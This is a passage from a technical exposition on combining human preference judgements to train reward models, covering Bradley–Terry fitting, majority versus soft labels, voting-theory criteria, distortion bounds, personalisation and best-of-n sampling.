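2. For each rater, estimate a table called a confusion matrix. Its entry C(*t*, *k*) is the probability that the rater reports label *k* when the true label is *t*. To compute it, take the pairs this rater judged, count each one in proportion to the current probability that its true label is *t*, and find the share on which the rater reported *k*. Also estimate π(*t*), the overall frequency of each true label.
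3. Update the probabilities for each pair. For each possible *t*, multiply π(*t*) by the entry C(*t*, *k*) from each rater's table, where *k* is the label that rater gave. Divide the results by their sum so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A full table is more useful than a single accuracy figure because it can capture habits, such as calling a tie whenever the choice is hard. Each round fits the recorded votes at least as well as the round before, but the process can settle on a solution that is better only than similar ones. A more serious problem is that the method estimates raters' reliability from how much they agree with each other, so if most raters share a misconception, the few who know better will look unreliable.

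Dawid–Skene probabilities also tend to be too high, as Singer and colleagues found across their human datasets. One likely reason is that step 3 multiplies the raters' probabilities as if their errors were independent, so it counts shared errors several times. Singer and colleagues averaged these probabilities with the vote shares and rescaled the result using some items with known answers. This cut the average error for majority voting from 12.0 to 8.5 points. The more complex method doesn't always pick better labels, either. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a simple majority did better with 10 to 20 fairly good raters.

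Huang and colleagues used the estimated labels to train language models by direct preference optimisation. They dropped probable ties and gave less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed, with an evenly split pair getting half the maximum weight. On MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, this approach raised a Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

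Knowing who the good raters were probably doesn't explain all of the Llama gain. Dropping the pairs on which raters had said they were least confident raised the win rate to 45.2%, about half the gain. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first judgement listed for each pair as one rater's work, the second as another's, and so on. The Llama model improved there too, from 35.0% to 36.7%, even though each of those "raters" may be a mixture of people. On MultiPref, most of the raters with the lowest scores had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting raters by how consistently they answer repeated questions, which would at least avoid penalizing consistent raters for unpopular opinions.

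### The Bradley–Terry model

A label compares two answers, but a reward model has to give every answer a number of its own. Counting wins, roughly as the Borda count does in elections, would flatter an answer that happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, accounts for the opponent. If the answers' scores are r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

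P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap, written σ(r_A − r_B). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, a probability *p* corresponds to a gap of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

One way to read the formula is that each rater sees each answer's true score plus a random error, with the same spread for every answer, and picks the answer that looks better. The formula also makes score gaps add up, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C about 84% of the time, though real votes may not follow this pattern.

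To fit the scores, a developer looks for those that make the recorded votes most probable. The likelihood of a set of votes is the product of σ(r_w − r_l) over all of them, where *w* is the answer that won and *l* the one that lost. Products of thousands of probabilities are awkward to compute, so developers take the logarithm, reverse its sign and average over the N votes. This gives the loss, which training makes as small as possible:

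loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln σ(r_w − r_l).

If the winner is 2 points ahead, a vote adds 0.13 to the sum. It adds 0.69 if the scores are level and 2.13 if the winner is 2 points behind, so confident mistakes cost the most. For a soft label *z*, the share of raters who prefer A, the loss on a pair is

−*z* ln σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − *z*) ln σ(r_B − r_A).

This equals the average loss over the separate votes. Liu and colleagues proved that any labels whose average matches the population's true split have the same expected loss, so vote shares differ from single votes only in being less noisy. In their simulated labelling experiment, a small Llama model trained on exact shares scored 81.9% on RewardBench, about five points higher than when trained on single votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) also compares training on shares with training on votes drawn at random from them, and notes that both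 have the same objective on average.

### Seventy raters out of a hundred

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. If *p* is the modelled probability of a vote for A, the likelihood is *p*⁷⁰(1 − *p*)³⁰, which is highest when *p* is 0.7. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is therefore ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

Now suppose the developer collects votes in groups of three and keeps only each group's majority. With the same 70–30 split, A wins a group with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, so the reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.784/0.216), or about 1.29. The gap has grown by half even though the voters' opinions are the same. With groups of eleven, it would be about 2.5. If the developer reduces all 100 votes to one label, no finite gap minimizes the loss on that pair, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. In practice, the other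 pairs and the end of training limit the gap.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports the same distortion in classifiers, where majority-vote labels systematically overstate the probability of the majority's choice. Using one randomly chosen annotation per example corrected a classifier's confidence about as well as using the full set of votes.

The exaggeration matters because later training converts score gaps into changes in how often the model writes each answer. In the standard set-up, ideal training multiplies the model's original odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the model at first writes A and B equally often and β is 0.25, a gap of 0.85 reduces B to about 1 in 31 of the times the model writes either answer, and a gap of 1.29 reduces it to about 1 in 175.

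If every label is a majority of three, a developer can undo most of this by making the penalty about 1.5 times as strong, because majority voting stretches small and large gaps by similar factors. It is harder to fix when some labels come from groups and others from individuals. Suppose A's advantage over B is clarity, and the reward model has learned from individual votes that a factual slip lowers the score by 1 point. A clear answer with a slip then scores below an unclear one without it if the clarity gap also comes from individual votes (0.85), but above it if the gap comes from majorities of three (1.29).

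There are reasons to use majority labels. If the 30 dissenters made mistakes, a developer may want the model to almost always write A. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that majority labels make the reward model give its top score to any answer that would beat every other answer in a majority vote. Averaging the separate votes does not guarantee this.

### Majority labels and soft labels in experiments

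Zhang and colleagues trained some Bradley–Terry reward models on majority labels and others on every individual vote. On MultiPref pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.79, against 0.67 for the model trained on every vote. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the figures were 0.66 and 0.58, where the ideal was 0.50. The difference between the models was smaller on HelpSteer2. Using every vote made the scores less extreme, but Zhang and colleagues found that these models still separated disputed answers about as decisively as agreed ones.

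The Bradley–Terry model can record a split vote only by moving the two scores closer together. Yet raters may split because the answers are equally good, or because one is much harder to judge. A variance-aware reward model gives each answer two numbers: a mean score *r* and a spread *s*, which says how widely raters' impressions of it vary. If the impressions follow a normal distribution, then

P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

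where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. A 70% preference for A could mean a gap of 0.74 with both spreads at 1, or a gap of 2.22 with both at 3. More votes on pairs can't settle the overall scale, because doubling every score and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix the scale by also asking whether each answer, taken alone, clears two quality thresholds, or anchors. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of impressions of an answer clear the lower threshold and 50% clear the higher, their mean is 1 and their spread is 1. If only 69% clear the lower threshold and 50% still clear the higher, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. The datasets had no such labels, so they produced them with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, or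 with DeepSeek language models as judges. They set the thresholds so that a quarter of answers fell below the lower one and a quarter above the higher.

They trained four kinds of reward model on four datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives results for their smallest models, which had about a billion parameters, with anchors from Skywork. The figure in brackets is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

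| Training data | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | Bradley–Terry, majority labels | Mean and spread | Mean and spread, with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% (0.264) | 58.6% (0.310) | 48.1% (0.264) | 67.0% (0.216) |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% (0.204) | 73.5% (0.198) | 68.7% (0.219) | 74.9% (0.200) |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% (0.222) | 64.8% (0.252) | 65.7% (0.237) | 71.6% (0.205) |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% (0.239) | 68.6% (0.270) | 70.6% (0.236) | 71.7% (0.210) |

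Soft labels did not reliably pick more winners than majority labels. On MultiPref, the majority-label model was far more accurate, though with a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, soft labels led 72.6% to 69.0%. Majority labels more consistently harmed the predicted probabilities. On three of the four datasets, their Brier scores were worse than those of a constant 50% prediction. Adding a spread without anchors brought no clear benefit.

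The anchored models were the most accurate throughout, but they had learned from extra information that no ordinary Bradley–Terry model in the comparison received. Some of the gain may come from copying Skywork, a much better reward model that scored 93.1% on RewardBench. Copying can't explain all of it, because one mid-sized model with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83.8%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself scored 81.7%. The PersonalLLM "votes" also came from ten reward models, not from people.

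Fang and colleagues then used models trained on MultiPref to steer a small language model, and had another reward model judge the results. During reinforcement learning, quality soon fell with majority labels and with the unanchored spread, but stayed stable with the anchored models. They also tried generating up to 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Subtracting a multiple of the spread from each score before choosing improved the results. An answer then needed both a good score and a fairly small spread to win.

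### Scores for answers nobody has rated

A reward model computes a score from the text of an answer, so it can score new answers, whereas a table of fitted scores would cover only those in the dataset. Developers usually take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs one number. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers that reflect features such as topic, tone and wording. The new layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Training adjusts both the language model and the new layer, so an unrated answer about tides gets a similar score to a popular answer about leap years that it resembles.

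Developers check this with aggregate accuracy on pairs kept out of training. This measure depends only on which answer scores higher, though *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives half credit for equal scores. In the 70-of-100 example, gaps of 0.85, 1.29 and 5 all count the same, so accuracy can be high even when the scores are badly exaggerated. The Brier score or the loss would show the exaggeration.

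A reward model may also be highly accurate only on answers like those in its training data. Suppose the two answers in each training comparison differ by about 100 words, and raters prefer the longer one 62% of the time. The model could fit this by adding half a point for every 100 words. If it applied the same rule to an answer with 1,000 extra words, it would add 5 points and predict a 99% chance of winning, although no rater had seen such an answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy on answers like its training data and its accuracy on the steered model's answers the reward-model generalisation gap. Steering makes this gap likely to matter because it favours whatever scores highly, including styles that were rare in the answers people judged.

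Reward models can lose a lot of accuracy when the test changes. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), reports that one model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones, and to 70.3% when they translated the prompts. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can match differently styled answers to requests that call for each style. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70% on this test, whereas a smaller model from the same family scored 93.1% on RewardBench.

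Padmakumar and colleagues also split their 150 pairs by source. The reward model's correlation with people's estimates of opinion was 0.73 on the 100 pairs from datasets it had trained on and 0.38 on the 50 pairs from two other datasets. They then trained a new version to score the winner further ahead when opinion was more united, which they judged by having Llama-3 70B vote ten times on each training pair. The correlation on the two unfamiliar datasets rose to 0.49, though 50 pairs is a small test.

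A variance-aware model can predict a large spread for a familiar answer that divides raters and a small spread for an answer unlike any in its data, so the spread doesn't reliably show whether an answer is unfamiliar. *RewardUQ* (2026) studies ways to estimate the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. One common approach is to train several reward models and see where their scores differ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine those scores: take the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. If three models score one answer 1, 3 and 5, and all score another 2.5, the first answer ranks higher by average and the second by lowest score. But if all three models have learned from the same votes that longer is better, they may all score a 1,000-word answer too highly.

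## Combining judgements when raters want different things

The previous section assumed that raters share one idea of a good answer. Even when they don't, developers usually pool everyone's votes and fit one set of scores. If one rater wants a short summary and another wants a long one, the fitting procedure settles the conflict by a rule that nobody chose.

### The rule inside the Bradley–Terry model

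In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model, such as the rater's identity, since developers combine the votes anonymously. They proved that if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives.

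Suppose 55 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and another 45 rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often raters prefer each answer to each of the others.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, but B has the higher average win rate, so the pooled score ranks B first. The best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C.

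The loss is lowest when its slope is zero for every answer, and that happens when, for each answer *i*,

Σ σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ p_ij,

where both sums run over the rivals *j*, and p_ij is the share of raters who prefer *i* to *j*. So the model has to match each answer's total wins, but it can get the individual pairs wrong. Raising an answer's score raises the left-hand side, which is why a higher score goes with a higher total. Here the fitted scores predict that B beats A 63% of the time, when only 45% of raters prefer it, and that B beats C 82% of the time instead of 100%. The two errors cancel.

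If the developer first reduces each pair to its majority label, A wins two pairs, B wins one and C wins none, which gives the order A, B, C. This order also has better aggregate accuracy than B, A, C, agreeing with the majority on all three pairs rather than two, and with 70% of individual votes rather than 67%.

### The case for A and the case for B

More than half of the raters think A is best, and B leads only because of C, which every rater thinks is worse than B. Without C, A wins by 55 to 45. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to answers that come up unequally often. If A and B are equally common in this example, the extended result puts B first once C makes up more than 10% of the sampled answers. In an example from the paper, raising a third answer's share from 2% to 4% reversed the order of the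 other two. Collecting more votes would not prevent the reversal, which happens even with unlimited data.

The case for B is that nobody ranks it last, while 45 raters rank A last. Whether that matters more than A's majority depends on how strongly the raters feel. Suppose the 55 value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 45 value B at 1 and A at 0. Then A averages 0.55 and B averages 0.945. If the 55 instead valued B at only 0.1 and the 45 valued A at 0.9, the rankings would be the same, but A would average 0.955 and B 0.505.

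An answer can also get the highest Borda count even if few people like it much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, yet the medium one has the highest Borda count. It wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons, but a developer who trains a model hard enough to maximise the Borda count will still get medium summaries.

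Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If 36 of the 55 raters who favour A pretended to like C better than B, B's average would fall to 54.5% and A would come first. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but people with a stake in what the model writes might.

### What voting theory asks of a rule

Voting theorists compare voting rules against properties that a fair rule should have. Xiao and colleagues use several of these properties to compare pooled votes with majority labels. They prove that with majority labels, the fitted scores follow the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many rivals it beats in a majority vote. The table assumes that every rater ranks every answer and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

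| Criterion | Meaning | Pooled votes (Borda) | Majority labels (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | If every rater prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y | Yes | Yes |
| Majority consistency | An answer that most raters rank first comes first | No | Yes |
| Condorcet consistency | An answer that beats every rival in a majority vote comes first | No | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority votes form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking | No | Yes |
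| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of X and Y depends only on how raters compare X and Y | No | No |

The last row reflects a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s. When there are three or more options, a rule that always produces a complete ranking can satisfy both the first and last criteria only by copying one rater's ranking and ignoring everyone else. A developer who wants to avoid this has to give up one of the two criteria or the guarantee of a complete ranking.

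Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Under the Copeland rule, all three tie. Conitzer and colleagues give a less symmetrical example with 23 voters, in which C wins under the Borda count. A wins under instant run-off, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, and B wins under ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle.

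Xiao and colleagues also suggest why pooled training has worked well despite failing most of these criteria. Developers usually pay for only one vote per pair, so that vote is also the majority, and the Borda and Copeland orders coincide. If an answer wins all its recorded comparisons, it gets the top score.

But this guarantee applies to the recorded votes, which may not match the population's preferences. Suppose a different, randomly chosen rater judges each pair in the 55/45 example. A wins both of its comparisons 30% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time, and the votes form a cycle the other 25%. A reward model trained on thousands of similar prompts would learn from the average result, which is 1.45 wins for B and 1.1 for A. Collecting one vote per pair therefore probably restores the Borda order.

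The table's first row can also fail in practice, because reward models compute scores from an answer's features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies scores that are weighted sums of fixed features. In its counterexample, every rater prefers one answer to a near-copy of it, but the fitted scores put the near-copy higher. This happens because the two answers differ slightly in features whose weights the model has to set to fit other, more contested pairs. The paper proves that any rule that fits such scores using only majority results must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference, and it presents a version of the Copeland rule that enforces unanimous preferences separately. Real training adjusts the features as well as the weights, so the result shows that the failure is possible but not how often it happens.

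### How much welfare a pooled score can lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem of strong minority preferences with an assistant that helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the customers come from high-income families, most vote against seeing the information and the assistant learns to leave it out. This saves most users a few seconds of reading, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

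Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad this can get. They suppose that each user values each answer between 0 and 1, and prefers A to B with probability σ(β(u_A − u_B)), where u_A and u_B are the user's own values and β measures how reliably votes follow them. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst case. They proved that if each user casts one vote, no method can guarantee a distortion below

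D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited users. When β is 1, a user who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 73% of the time, and D is 1.08. When β is 5, the same user picks it 99% of the time and D is 2.53, so the method may deliver only 40% of the best average value.

More reliable voters make the worst case worse because their votes carry less information about strength of feeling. When votes are noisy, people who hardly care split almost evenly, but when β is high, mild and strong preferences produce nearly the same votes. For example, let β be 5, and suppose about 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every pair of answers then splits the vote 50–50, even though A is worth 0.20 to the average user and each of the others is worth 0.08.

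Pooled Bradley–Terry scores have a weaker guarantee. If the developer picks the top-scoring answer, distortion can't exceed D², or about 6.4 when β is 5, and for large β the worst case is at least about twice D. If there is a limit on how far the model may drift from its original behaviour, distortion can grow exponentially with β. In the proof, nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer that the limit prevents the model from choosing. The scores fit those comparisons well but fit poorly for the rarely compared pair that the model must choose between, so a tiny minority's favourite gets the higher score. The proof requires a large mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether distortion can grow exponentially without one.

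Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee, D. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote, rather than giving answers scores. In the three-way cycle it would use each answer a third of the time, and in the 55/45 example it would always choose A. The guarantee covers only the worst case. If the 55 raters barely prefer A to B and the other 45 hate A, Nash learning does badly while the pooled score does well.

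Shirali and colleagues think a single model should aim for the highest average value, but they proved that no method can reliably learn the order of those averages from anonymous votes. If developers know which votes came from the same person, even two votes per rater are enough to estimate how much tastes vary and partly correct the training. Most developers could easily record this information.

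### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a spread, like the variance-aware models in the previous section. The other predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. Both also provide a measure of hidden context, r² = V / (V + W), where V is the variance of the mean scores across answers and W is the average variance of the scores predicted for each answer. A low r² means that much of the variation comes from something other than the text.

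One test of this method used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters were asked to choose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The reward model was trained without information about which instruction applied. With the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness votes, 0.77 on the harmlessness votes and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined value shows that the method detected the conflict.

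They also collected pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one, and how often its scores matched raters' choices of the more helpful reply to an ordinary prompt.

| Reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness votes | 52.4% | 72.6% |
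| Ordinary, harmlessness votes | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the bottom 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range of scores did not help by itself, and judging replies by the mean of that range did worse than using an ordinary score. The improvement came from judging each reply by the low end of its range, which penalises replies that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. This caution is sensible against jailbreaks, but it also makes a model bland. If summaries are judged by their least satisfied readers, the medium one that everyone values at 1 beats the long one that a third of readers value at 4.

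### Protecting the group that does worst

A developer who knows which groups the raters belong to can try to improve results for the group that the model serves worst. In the 55/45 example, if each rater gets 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a last, always choosing A leaves the smaller group with nothing, and always choosing B gives each member of the larger group 1 point. Using A a third of the time and B the rest gives both groups an average of 1.33, the most that the worse-off group can get. But the mix would be the same if the smaller group had five members instead of 45, so this method can let a few people outweigh almost everyone else.

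Shirali and colleagues object that votes don't show who is worst off. A vote depends only on the differences between a person's scores for the options, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores would leave every vote unchanged but could make another group look worse off. The options would still rank in the same order by average score. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem.

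In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the model give different people different answers. Their algorithm keeps a separate mix of answers for each group, and the groups may overlap. When a rater arrives, the algorithm blends the mixes for that rater's groups, shows a pair of answers and records one vote. It then shifts those groups' mixes towards the winner and gives more weight to mixes that outperform the blend. They proved that each group's distortion, measured against the best fixed mix for that group, ends up close to D or lower.

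One test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one vote per person. The people fell into six overlapping groups, including everyone, people with children and people who work from home. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under the method, 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 when coffees were served at random. Nash learning, which trained on everyone's votes, had therefore left some group worse off than no training. In a second test, a language model playing sixteen kinds of reader rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and the worst-served group's average distortion was 1.07 under the method, 1.36 under Nash learning and 1.74 when answers were chosen at random.

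Both tests involved choosing among a few fixed options, and Brodkey and colleagues had seen some of the coffee data before they picked the groups. The method also requires a list of groups in advance and information about which ones each user belongs to, and it doesn't protect groups that aren't on the list. Covering a group that makes up 1% of raters takes about ten times as many raters in total as covering one that makes up 10%.

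### Choosing a jury

A developer can choose who votes instead of changing the formula. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from research on citizens' assemblies, which studies how to select small panels that represent a population. They also consider letting the people affected elect representatives or pass their votes to someone they trust. In a small panel, random selection can change the result. A random jury of eleven from the 55/45 population would prefer A to B only 63% of the time, whereas reserving six seats for the larger group and five for the smaller would always give A the majority.

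A jury doesn't have to mirror the population. The college company could give half the seats to low-income students, although they are a fifth of its customers, because they have more at stake. It could also model each rater separately and predict how a chosen panel would vote on a new answer, so it wouldn't have to convene one each time. But the developer can determine the outcome in advance by choosing who gets the seats. The predicted votes may also be wrong for the minorities the jury was meant to include, because they supply the fewest votes to learn from.

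### An experiment on groups, scales and disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how such choices change a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, producing 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

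Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on this than White participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings and probably describe differences in odds, not in scores. People within each group also disagreed a good deal.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the data. GPT-4o-mini, which had agreed with human experts 85% of the time in a check, scored the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity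 by 0.035 more than training on men's.

The format of the data had larger effects. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Choice | Version of the data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two points | −0.198 |
| Handling of disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | Average rating | −0.229 |
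| | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| | One rating per reply | −0.146 |
| | Only replies with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information. The strongest evidence is that average ratings worked much better than majority votes, even though both give the model one label per reply. The result for requiring full agreement is weaker evidence, because that rule discarded about 85% of the replies. Keeping every rating also worked better than keeping one at random, whereas Meta's researchers found that one random label per pair was enough. Ali and colleagues had only 1,761 replies, so extra ratings may have mattered more in their study.

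The training method also affected how much toxicity fell. When the models learned from toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings together, direct preference optimisation lowered toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning, lowered it by 0.020. With toxicity ratings alone, direct preference optimisation lowered toxicity by 0.243, so pursuing both goals at once made the reduction smaller.

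All these results depend on how GPT-4o-mini scores toxicity and emotional awareness, so they show which data moved the models furthest by that one standard. Ali and colleagues did not ask liberals, conservatives or anyone else whether they preferred the model trained on their own group's ratings, which is what a developer worried about pluralism would most want to know.

### Keeping more than one answer

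A model can also vary its answers. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model could give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. The minority's preferred answer then still appears, but users get the answer they prefer only 52% of the time on average (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if the model always gives the majority's. Conitzer and colleagues mention putting several representative answers into one reply, which suits a controversial question better than a short story.

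Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that asking for a single winner hides how many answers people would accept. For example, both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, can be good answers to a question about Malaysia's independence. They recruited 20 Malaysians to judge 107 prompts, each with three replies. Three people judged each prompt, marking each reply as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two replies had majority support.

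That figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support. The observed figure therefore shows that people are tolerant, but not that different cultural viewpoints influenced their choices. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that influence. Tolerance still matters to a developer because if each of the 100 raters in the earlier example would accept their top two answers, all of them would accept B.

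### One model for everyone or one for each user

If the software knew which of the two groups a user belonged to, it could give A to the 55 and B to the 45, and everyone would get their first choice. Gârbacea (2026) builds on this possibility in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that a pooled score describes an average user who may not exist. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and directness gets a model that is wrong for them in all three ways. Personalisation would help such people without making the model worse for the majority.

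The simplest way to personalise a model is to put a description of the user's tastes into the prompt. A developer can also store a small set of extra parameters for each user, or split the reward model into a shared part and a personal part. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised tasks, and a system that serves thousands of sets of user parameters from one graphics processor. Shirali and colleagues are more concerned about the resources needed to train and store a separate reward model for every type of user. New users also have no history to learn from, and the history of a person who reverses a third of their choices within days is noisy. The possible gain from personalisation depends on how much people's lasting tastes differ.

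Gârbacea responds to the objection that pooled models already satisfy most people by arguing that users can't know what they are missing. That may be true, but it is a reason to compare pooled and personalised models, and it doesn't show that personalised models would do better.

The case for a shared standard is that people can check it. If a model behaves much the same way for everyone, an auditor can test it, users know what to expect, and a regulator can hold the company responsible for a bad answer. With a billion personal versions, a fault may affect only a few people, whose versions nobody thinks to test. Two users might also get different accounts of the same event, each shaped to fit what that user already believes. Gârbacea herself warns that detailed profiles would make manipulation easier, expose private information and trap people in their present tastes. These risks make it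 hard to accept her claim that personalisation leaves nobody worse off.

She proposes personalising within limits. Tone, length, format and technical level could vary freely, while factual accuracy and safety would be the same for everyone. Responses on political and other value-laden topics could vary somewhat, with extra safeguards. She also argues that pooled models affect opinion too, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

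These limits seem right for the clearest cases. Giving bullet points to a user who wants them harms nobody, and raters' votes should never change the date a model gives for an election. But style and accuracy aren't always separate. If a user likes short, vivid answers, a personalised model might well explain leap years without mentioning the rule about century years, and the user would then believe that 1900 was a leap year.

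## Using the score to change the model's outputs

Fitting a reward model does not change the language model. To change its outputs, a developer can use the scores to pick among finished answers, to choose examples for the model to imitate, or to guide reinforcement learning. A developer can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the recorded comparisons.

### Picking the best of several answers

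Best-of-n sampling needs no further training. The model writes n answers to the user's prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. In the leap-year example, 30 in 100 of the model's original answers were in the style of B, with its runner and laps. If answers in that style always score higher than the others, the user sees one whenever the model writes at least one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, with four answers and 99.7% with sixteen.

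The model must then write sixteen times as much for each question, so best-of-n suits a quick trial of a new reward model, or a product with a small number of users who can wait. It also works when the developer has no access to the model's internal numbers.

Developers measure how far any of these methods has moved a model by the KL divergence. If π₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y and π(y) is the new one,

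KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, it cannot exceed ln n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists with similar bounds for other measures. The bound is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so it grows slowly even though the cost grows in step with n.

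The bound is derived from the probability that an answer wins. Suppose a share u of the model's original answers score below a particular answer. That answer wins if the other n − 1 attempts all score below it, so selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). If no two answers tie, the logarithm of this factor averages ln n − (n − 1)/n over the winners.

The model moves less than this if it often gives the same answer. If it has only two equally likely answers, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however large n is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives another upper bound that uses the chosen answer's probability, and for n = 16 this bound is also 0.69 in the two-answer case.

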